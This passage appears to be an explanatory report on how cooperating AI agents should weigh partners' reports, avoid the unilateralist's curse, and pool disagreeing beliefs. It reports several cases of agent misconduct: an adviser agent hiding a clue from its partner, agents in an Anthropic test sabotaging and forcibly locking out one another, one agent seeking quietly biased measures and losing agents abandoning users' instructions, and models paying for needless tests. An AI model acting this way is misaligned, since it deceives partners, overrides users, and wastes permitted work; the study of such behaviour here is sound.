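The new algorithm nearly matched the combined score for sharing everything, while using the same amount of communication as the older method. But the gain is uncertain, because the combined scores differ by at most 0.15 and each has an error range of about ±0.4 or ±0.5 over 75 runs. A quarter of the choices still didn't match, perhaps because the new algorithm accepted any action with at least a 0.2 probability of being optimal. A stricter setting would have required more communication.

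The algorithm handles only two robots. The number of combinations it must consider also grows quickly with the number of unshared readings. If each robot had ten unshared readings with two possible values each, step 4 would involve 1,024 × 1,024 combinations, or about a million. Each robot must also know how accurate its partner's sensors are and how actions change the world, and any data they share must arrive instantly and without errors.

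The robots must also start from a common prior. Suppose robot A's prior for East is 0.8 and robot B's is 0.3, neither has seen any evidence, and each assumes that the other shares its prior. A would be certain that going East together is optimal and that B will choose it. B would be certain of the same about West. Neither would see a need to communicate, and they would split up.

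## When should one agent trust what another reports?

If robots A and B did talk, B might tell A, "West is open, and I'll meet you there." Before acting on this, A has to consider whether B wants them both to escape, whether B believes what it says, whether that belief is likely to be right, and whether B will actually go West. A may trust B's goal, honesty, competence and follow-through to different degrees. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) draws on research that separates the decision to depend on a partner from how able, well-meaning and principled that partner seems.

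A shared objective justifies trust only in a partner's goal, and only if the agents know they share it. An agent with the same goal can still be mistaken, and it can fail to do what it promised, as some of the paired coding agents did. It can even mislead its partner to help the team, as the adviser did by hiding a clue from the decision maker.

A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that agents will listen to each other. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, they don't bind the sender, and the receiver can't verify them. When the agents' interests match, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows. But there is always another in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make its messages informative.

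### How much trust does a report need?

Suppose A thinks East is passable with probability 0.8, and B reports that West is the passable exit. B will follow A to either exit, so A only has to decide whether the report is right. If B's sensor works, its reports are right 95% of the time. If the sensor is broken, they are no better than a coin toss. Let t be A's probability, before hearing the report, that the sensor works.

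If West is open, B reports West with probability 0.95t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.45t. If East is open, B reports West with probability 0.5 − 0.45t. A's odds for East were 4 to 1, so they become:

4 × (0.5 − 0.45t) / (0.5 + 0.45t)

A should switch to West when this is below 1, which happens when t is above two-thirds. At two-thirds, B's reports are right 80% of the time overall, which equals A's initial confidence in East. When t is below two-thirds, A should still go East, but with less confidence than before the report. At t = 0.5, its probability for East falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

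Doubts about B's honesty raise the threshold. If the alternative to an informative report is a lie that is wrong 95% of the time, instead of a coin toss, A should switch only if t is above five-sixths. Such a lie is much less likely when A knows that B shares A's objective, so A can act on weaker evidence of B's competence.

The report should also lower A's trust in B, because a broken sensor is more likely than a working one to contradict what A already believes. If t was two-thirds before the report, A should now give the sensor a 0.48 probability of working. But A shouldn't compare 0.48 with the two-thirds threshold, because the formula already accounts for how surprising the report was.

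Whether an agent will do what it said can matter even when its report is worthless. Suppose B won't follow A but has said that it will go West, and splitting up has a payoff of 1. Even if A is certain that B's sensor is broken, A would rather go West with B than split up, so A should go West if it is more than 87.5% sure that B will.

### What does a track record add?

A can estimate t from B's earlier reports if A later learned which exit was open. Each correct report multiplies the odds that B's sensor works by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If A starts with even odds, one correct report brings them to 1.9 to 1, just short of the 2 to 1 A needs, and a second brings them to 3.6 to 1. A single mistake would then reduce them to 0.36 to 1, and B would need three more correct reports to bring them back above 2 to 1.

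An agent's good record may not apply to the current task. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent assigns jobs in several domains, and a software change then affects performance in only one of them. Results from the other domains provide no evidence about the affected one. An agent's success with help is also weak evidence that it can work alone.

An agent that is too cautious may never build up a record of how its partner performs. In the same scenario, the agent can pay for a backup that guarantees the job gets done. The backup protects it from a bad result, but the agent learns nothing about how well its usual partner would have performed.

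### Working with strangers

An agent that has just met its partner has no track record to go on. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that can work well with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests whether language models can do this through conversation, credits Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken with introducing the problem in 2005, and Peter Stone and colleagues with formally defining it in 2010. *ReCollab* (2025) contrasts ad hoc teamwork, where the designer controls only one agent, with methods that train the whole team.

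Such an agent can learn about its partner by watching what it does. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built BayesBeliefAgent, which does this in the kitchen game Overcooked. It can see its partner's moves but not which task the partner is working on. It starts with a probability for each task, based on how often the partner seems to have done that task before. It then raises the probability of tasks that would explain the partner's latest moves.

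For example, suppose there are only two tasks, and the partner has fetched ingredients three times and served a meal once. The agent adds one to each count so that no task starts at zero, which gives fetching a probability of 4/6, or odds of 2 to 1. The partner then makes two moves, each three times as likely if it is serving as if it is fetching. The odds that it is fetching are now 2 to 9, a probability of about 0.18.

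LLM agents often continue with a plan that no longer fits, even when they know what their partner is doing. BayesBeliefAgent interrupts its own task if it had been confident in its best guess about the partner's task and the partner's moves would have been unlikely under that guess. Goel and colleagues found that this reduced the share of decisions in which the agent was right about its partner's task but did something that didn't complement it. Simpler rules for when to replan could earn similar rewards only by replanning more than 100 times per game, at least ten times as often as BayesBeliefAgent.

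The method is less reliable with strangers because the agent doesn't know how they carry out each task and assumes they do it the way the agent would. If a partner fetches ingredients by an unusual route, the agent might think it is doing something else.

### When is a report worth checking?

A needs less trust in B if B sends its evidence as well as its conclusion. Suppose B reports West and can also send a camera image that shows whether its sensor was working. At t = 0.5, A would go East without the image and expect a payoff of 6.0. There is a 32% chance that the image shows a working sensor, in which case A would go West and expect 8.3. Otherwise A would ignore the report, go East and expect 8. The average is 8.1, so the image raises the team's expected payoff by about 2. Some evidence, such as a proof that Lean can check, removes nearly all need for trust.

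But checking is useful only if the result could change A's decision. If A had given East a probability above 0.95, even a report from a working sensor wouldn't make it go West. The image then wouldn't help A make this choice, even if A learned a lot about B from it.

Chu and Huang tested how well seven LLMs make such decisions, using 324 scenarios with three decisions each. The models could rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over, depending on the scenario. Each scenario specified how the partner's performance could vary and what each action cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

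Many of the mistakes were unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was to skip testing a partner's work, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Models also skipped some tests that were worth their price.

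Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but were still too cautious. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose more protection than they needed both times, with the performance-based contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure.

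Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence in 24 of the scenarios. This corrected some errors but introduced others, so poor estimates of a partner's reliability weren't the only problem. The benchmark is less informative about how models would judge a real partner, because its scenarios include the rules partners follow, which an agent would normally have to discover.

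### One scout that lies

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect an unreliable source without being warned that there might be one. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. It depended on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

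Anthropic compared the listener's decisions with those of two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identified it. In the routing task, accuracy fell as the unreliable scout lied more often, but Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that identified the liar.

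One of the scouts was deceptive, so they did not all share an objective. But a listener could use the same method to find an honest teammate with a faulty instrument, because false reports lead to contradictions whether the source is lying or mistaken. The method needs several sources that don't make the same mistakes. If two scouts misread a map in the same way, the listener might exclude the only scout that was right.

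Agents running on the same model may often share such mistakes. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

Errors can also spread when agents repeat what they have heard. Suppose A gives East a probability of 0.8, and B, whose reports are right 70% of the time, says that West is open. Two teammates then pass on B's report without saying that it came from B. If A treats the three messages as independent, its probability for East falls to 0.24 and it goes West. But A has received only one piece of evidence, which should have lowered the probability to 0.63. Agents can avoid this by saying whether they saw something themselves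 or heard it from someone else.

### Why not distrust everyone a little more?

An agent that has relied on bad reports might respond by becoming more suspicious of all reports. This would protect it from unreliable partners, but it would also lose the help of reliable ones. Suppose A meets many partners, each of which reports an exit. Some have working sensors and the rest have broken ones, as before. A can ignore every report and go East, follow every report, or follow only those from working sensors:

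| A's policy | Expected payoff if 50% of sensors work | Expected payoff if 80% of sensors work |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every report | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Follow every report | 7.25 | 8.60 |
| Follow only reports from working sensors | 8.75 | 9.20 |

If A trusts all partners equally, it can get at most 8.00 in the first case and 8.60 in the second. It does better in both cases if it can tell the partners apart.

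General suspicion is especially harmful in hidden-profile tasks, because a suspicious listener may dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that making agents more skeptical would therefore protect them from liars but make them worse at these tasks, and making them more trusting would do the reverse. However, Mythos 5 did comparatively well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a more capable model may be able to improve at both.

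Human institutions make trust depend on the source and the circumstances. In Anthropic's examples, courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and people who deceive others risk their reputations. AI agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. A team could partly make up for this by recording each member's reports on each subject. It could also ask a dissenting member for evidence before dismissing that member's report.

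### Mistaking a colleague for a saboteur

So far, A has doubted B's report but not B's intentions. In another August 2026 experiment, Anthropic showed what can happen when agents wrongly assume that others are hostile. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite a single Python program, each in a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

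With every model Anthropic tested, agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one agent gave up, and others when all three agreed on a way to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, including dozens of unresolved runs for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Even in some Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview runs that reached a truce, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done.

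Agents often reached a truce after realising that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then explained the conflict in writing, apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to step in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its language. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so even a peaceful settlement could leave users without what they had asked for.

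The agents in this experiment had different goals, because they couldn't all complete their instructions. The results show how false beliefs about intent can escalate a conflict, but not how agents that share a goal behave.

However, agents that share a goal can face similar evidence. The two agents that kept reversing each other's setting both wanted the program to work, but each saw its partner undo its work. Suppose an agent thinks an unfamiliar colleague is six times as likely to have a different view of the task as to be a saboteur. If both kinds of colleague would be equally likely to undo the agent's work, seeing it undone shouldn't change that ratio. The agent would learn more by asking the colleague what it is trying to do. If the agent retaliates instead, it gives its colleague a much better reason to suspect sabotage.

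Agents may also be unsure how much their partners trust them. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) studies this uncertainty in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, some players are honest and always cooperate. The others choose whether to cooperate, but suffer a moral penalty if they defect against an honest partner.

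Lukyanov and Li compare players who know they trust each other equally with players who don't know how much their partner trusts them. Not knowing makes cooperation less likely when trust is low, because a partner who is more willing to cooperate is mainly more tempting to exploit. It makes cooperation more likely when trust is high, because defecting then risks the moral cost of betraying an honest partner, so a partner's willingness to cooperate encourages a player to cooperate too.

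These results depend on the temptation to defect, which is absent when agents share a payoff and know it. They may be more relevant to agents that share a goal but aren't sure they do, since such an agent might protect itself against a partner it expects to defect.

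## When should an agent act alone?

An agent that doubts its teammates' reports may prefer to act alone. This is risky when every teammate could do the same. If any member of a group can take an action that affects them all, the action will happen as soon as the most optimistic member favors it, even if all the others think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise among unselfish, unbiased agents, as long as they disagree about what would be best for everyone.

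One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits there and hadn't. Austin expected them to do little harm, but they multiplied and became one of the country's most hated pests.

### The most optimistic of five agents

Suppose five agents maintain a program, and any of them can release an update to its users. The update's true value to the team is V. Each agent estimates V with an independent random error and releases the update if its estimate is positive.

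If V is negative, let p be the probability that one agent's estimate is positive anyway. Each agent correctly holds back with probability 1 − p, so N agents all hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them releases the harmful update is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For example, suppose V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent goes wrong if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that at least one of five agents goes wrong is 58%, and with 20 agents it is 97%. If the five agents took a majority vote, the vote would go wrong only if at least three of them were wrong, which happens 3% of the time.

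A developer who tested only one agent would see the 16% and might not expect the 58%. Ariel Flint, who studied bias in groups of AI agents, warns in an announcement from City St George's, University of London, that current tests may miss risks that appear only in groups of a particular size.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) explains why majority voting works well here. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that an odd number of agents choose between two options, that they judge independently, and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one-half. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises with the number of agents and approaches 1.

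Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the reverse side of this theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it. When V = −1, the highest of five estimates averages 0.16, and the highest of 20 averages 0.87.

The reverse problem occurs when any agent can block an action. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, so the most pessimistic member can stop a resolution that the other four think would do good. The table shows both problems for the five agents with the update. The last column assumes that half of all updates are worth +1 and the other half −1.

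| Who decides | Harmful updates released | Useful updates released | Average payoff per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent chosen in advance | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| All five must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% | 0.21 |

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Agents in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block an action alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

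Agents can first share their evidence and reasoning. If the five agents averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the harmful update only 1.3% of the time. An average does better than a vote because it accounts for the strength of each agent's evidence. But agents may not have time to talk, or may not know who else is able to act. Sometimes sharing the information is the disputed action, as when scientists disagree about publishing a dangerous discovery. Discussion may also leave the agents divided, since Aumann's theorem rules out disagreement only under strict conditions, or it may lead them to agree on a mistake. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of some small language models became confident of false claims by talking to one another.

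Agents that can't communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if none of the others acts, so it should estimate the action's value assuming the others hold back. In that case their estimates were probably low, which is a reason to lower its own. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because whoever wins has probably overestimated it.

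Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be if V varies from case to case with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of V. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

To see why, suppose one of two agents has an estimate of 0.54. Half of the variation in its estimates comes from error, so it should expect V to be only 0.27. Its decision matters only if the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, and taking this into account lowers the expected value to zero. With a threshold of 1, four agents would release 9% of updates worth −1 and 94% of updates worth +1. If they acted on any positive estimate, they would release 50% of updates worth −1.

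This method works less well when agents have only a favorable or unfavorable impression, because they can't require unusually strong evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which draws on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries, examines this case. If all the other agents act whenever their impressions are favorable, an agent's decision matters only when the others' impressions are all unfavorable, so it should not act even if its own is favorable. But if everyone refrains for this reason, an agent learns nothing from the others' inaction and should act on a favorable impression after all. In the equilibrium the essay describes, agents with favorable impressions act with a fixed probability.

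In one of the essay's examples, 15 agents each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad actions are equally likely. Each agent should act on a favorable impression only about 15% of the time. Even so, the group takes 43% of the bad actions and misses 18% of the good ones. Letting one agent decide would be better, with an error rate of 25%, and a majority vote would be much better, with an error rate of about 2%.

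The third remedy is for agents to follow a group rule even when they disagree with the result. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." The rule could be as arbitrary as letting the tallest agent decide. This removes the group's bias towards acting, although that agent will still make mistakes. Groups can also follow existing laws, or agree to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. If agents can't hold a vote, each can predict the result and act only if it expects a majority in favor.

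### What do the critics reject?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but questions how often it applies, because one agent's decision is often not final. In one of his examples, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for development, even though competitors might have rejected it, because it will go through many later tests for such dangers. With five agents acting independently, later tests that stopped 95% of harmful projects would cut the share that go ahead from 58% to 3%.

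Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection. He mentions small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he expects future AI to fit all three.

Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that pressure to conform, loyalty to friends and the threat of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity could make them too cautious. It cites people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

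Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference to authority. The right amount of extra caution therefore depends on how cautious agents already are. If four agents already refuse to act on an estimate below 1, more caution would only make them miss good opportunities. Designers of AI agents would need to measure how cautious their agents are, since the pressures on people may not affect software.

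Commenters on the essay also object that its model assumes everyone wants the same result, which probably wasn't true of Galileo and the Catholic Church, or of Daniel Ellsberg and the officials whose conduct he exposed by leaking the Pentagon Papers. This objection doesn't apply to agents that share an objective. One commenter recommends that people form their own views but use many people's views to choose important actions. Voting depends on these independent views, because agents that copy each other's opinions add nothing to the vote.

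Another argument for letting agents act alone is that more good ideas get tried. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare polyarchies, in which any unit can approve a project, with hierarchies, in which a project needs several approvals. They conclude that the conditions under which polyarchies do better seem more plausible than those under which hierarchies do. In the update example, letting any agent release an update and requiring all five to agree have the same average payoff of 0.21, but only because useful and harmful updates are equally common and equally important. If useful updates were more common or more valuable, letting any agent release one would be better.

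However, a majority vote does better than both in this example. Letting any agent act would beat the vote only if missing a useful update were about 18 times as bad as releasing a harmful one. To justify acting alone on these grounds, an agent would have to show that the possible benefits are unusually large.

The basic model also assumes that consulting others takes no time. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the benefit of more evaluations against their cost, and derive how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. A quick decision by one agent can be better than a more accurate vote that takes longer.

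### Copies of one model

All the figures above assume that agents make independent errors. If five copies of one model have the same evidence and make exactly the same errors, either all of them release a harmful update or none does. The probability of a harmful release then falls from 58% back to 16%, but a majority vote also goes wrong 16% of the time because all five votes are the same.

Such copies shouldn't raise their thresholds either. A copy with an estimate of 0.5 can infer that the others have the same estimate, so their not having acted yet isn't evidence against the update. If the copies waited for an estimate above 1, they would release only 50% of updates worth +1, instead of 84%.

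Real agents usually fall in between. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs, and estimated how strongly the models' underlying judgments erred together, beyond what their error rates would predict. When one model judged the same item repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Between open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

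The table applies a correlation of 0.6 to the five agents' estimates of an update worth −1:

| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 38% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 12% | 16% |

Adding voters helps little when agents tend to make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, a majority would be wrong about 10% of the time no matter how many agents voted, because voting can't remove the error they share.

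N votes with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven open-weight models to judge the same answers ten times. On the main test set, the ten judgments carried about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Copies of a model may make less similar errors when they have seen different evidence, so a team of copies probably gains more from sharing what each has seen than from voting on what they have all seen.

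### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one statement relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth only 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

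Using more capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Numerical estimates, which matter most for the curse, can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different developers. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

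Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong. Disagreement is normal even in a good group. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases.

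Shared errors also mean that a vote can overrule the more accurate agents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that combining models rarely beat the best one. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong at once 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied, though this estimate rests on only 17 problems.

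A lower correlation between agents' errors may also have little practical effect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read models' judgments from their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. This is because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two agents each err 16% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both are wrong only from about 7% to 6%.

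Choosing models for their differences can still help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended questions. Groups of five chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other equally capable groups. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was a better way to pick the right answer from one model's 12 candidates than a vote among those candidates, on all seven benchmarks.

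### When is it reasonable to go ahead?

The case for acting alone is stronger if the team can easily undo the result. In the update example, letting any agent act beats a majority vote if a harmful update loses less than about one-eighteenth of what a useful one gains. A team that can restore the old version within minutes might meet this condition. But some harm may occur before anyone notices, and agents that still disagree may keep reversing each other's changes.

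Urgency is another reason not to wait for a vote, and a team can prepare for it by choosing one agent in advance to decide alone. In the update example, the vote earns 0.13 more on average than the chosen agent, so that agent should decide alone if the delay would lose more than 0.13. The others should leave the decision to it, because letting any of the five act earns only 0.21 on average, compared with 0.34 for the chosen agent.

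Better information can also outweigh the benefit of a vote. An agent whose errors are typically about half as large as its teammates' is as reliable alone as a majority of five ordinary agents. It needs good evidence of this advantage, such as a sensor that the others lack, because an agent that has overestimated the action's value may be just as confident. If there is time, it should usually share the evidence before acting.

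An agent that can't consult the others should require stronger evidence before acting if many of them could take the same action and their errors are likely to be largely independent. This extra caution is unnecessary if acting alone can't make the team worse off, as with the robot that had a sensor but no radio and could see that West was open.

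## How should a team choose when its members still disagree?

Agents may still disagree after consulting each other. Suppose robots A and B have discussed the exits until more discussion wouldn't help, and A still gives East a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.3. They can combine their probabilities into one, which is called pooling, and act on the result, or they can agree on which of them decides.

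### Two ways to pool probabilities

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the pooled probability of East is:

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

With equal weights, the average of the agents' probabilities is 0.55. Logarithmic pooling instead averages the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as raising each agent's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. A's odds for East are 4 and B's are 3/7, so equal weights give pooled odds of √(4 × 3/7) ≈ 1.31, or a probability of 0.57.

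By either method, the robots should go East together. When two agents have equal weights, both methods always select the same exit, but the choice between that exit and a third option may depend on the method. Going East together is worth 5.5 under linear pooling and 5.7 under logarithmic pooling, so if splitting up were worth 5.6, the robots would split up under linear pooling and go East under logarithmic pooling.

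Neither method is the same as multiplying independent evidence, which gave 0.63 when both robots had started at 0.5 and seen smoke in different corridors. The table compares all three:

| A's probability | B's probability | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling | Multiplying independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

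Pooling the agents' beliefs wastes some of their evidence when each agent has independent evidence, but it avoids double-counting when they have all seen the same evidence. If the agents differ only in their priors, the team has to decide how much weight to give each prior.

The two kinds of pooling differ most when one agent is very confident. Under logarithmic pooling, an agent that gives an exit a probability of zero rules it out for the whole team. This is reasonable if agents are that confident only when they have proof, but dangerous if they are often overconfident.

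### Why a shared payoff makes compromise easier

Pooling is much harder for a group whose members also want different things. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes an impossibility result that Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose each member of a group maximises an expected payoff, and the group must do the same, using one set of probabilities and one set of payoffs. The group must also respect unanimity, so if every member prefers one plan to another, the group must prefer it too. If the members differ in both beliefs and values, then under some technical conditions the group can meet both requirements only by copying one member's probabilities or payoffs. Under a stricter version of unanimity, it can't meet both at all.

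*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both would like the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this rule, compared with 20 from an even split and 3 from the opposite rule.

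But a group that cares equally about Alice and Bob doesn't mind which of them gets the whole cake, so it can't prefer the rule they both want to the opposite rule, however likely it thinks red is. It would prefer that rule only if it favored Alice and thought red more likely, or favored Bob and thought green more likely.

Robots A and B don't have this problem, because every result has the same payoff for both. Suppose the team values each plan by a weighted sum of its members' expectations:

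w × (A's expected payoff) + (1 − w) × (B's expected payoff)

The two terms differ only in their probabilities, so the sum equals the expected payoff under linear pooling. With equal weights, going East is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, which is also the payoff of 10 times the pooled probability of 0.55. The team acts like a single agent with a mixed prior. It also respects unanimity, because a plan that both robots prefer always has the higher sum.

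A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one member without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto optimal plan maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. For example, the coin toss between exits is optimal if A's weight is 0.4, because the pooled probability of East is then 0.5.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

A team that chooses its plan in advance should let the weight it gives each member change as it learns more. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties that know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and must choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. If the policy is Pareto optimal, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine observes, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

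Suppose robots A and B start with equal weights. On the way to the exits, they will see whether the lights in the stairwell are on. A thinks this has a probability of 0.6 and B thinks 0.2, and neither thinks the lights have anything to do with the exits. If the lights are on, A's new weight is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the lights are on, B's weight falls to 0.25, and the pooled probability of East rises from 0.55 to 0.675. If the lights are off, A's weight falls to one-third, and the pooled probability falls to 0.47. The team should therefore go East if the lights are on and West if they are off.

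Both robots prefer this plan to the coin toss, from which each expected only 5. A expects 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 from the plan, and B expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2. The plan is a kind of bet in which the robot that predicts the lights better chooses the exit, and each robot expects to win.

When the parties have different values, as Alice and Bob do, the better predictor also gets more of what it wants. With a shared payoff, the shift in weight toward the better predictor is only Bayesian updating about whose world model is more accurate. If a team keeps the weights fixed, its answer can depend on whether it pools beliefs before or after updating. Suppose a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates East. If the robots average their beliefs with equal weights and then update, they get a probability of 0.83 for East. If they update separately and then average, they get 0.79, because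 equal weights ignore that A had thought the reading more likely than B had. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.84 in either order, as long as the robots agree on how accurate the sensor is.

### Why the losing agent may withdraw

The agent that loses weight in the team's decision may no longer want to follow the plan. If splitting up is worth 4 and the lights are on, B would rather go West alone than follow A East, just as it would after losing the coin toss. B never thought the lights were relevant, so seeing them hasn't changed its view of the exits. If the lights were off, A would be tempted to withdraw instead. The robots therefore have to commit to the plan before they see the lights.

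*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simulation in which this temptation appeared. An agent moved around a grid on behalf of two parties. The first party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves would fail.

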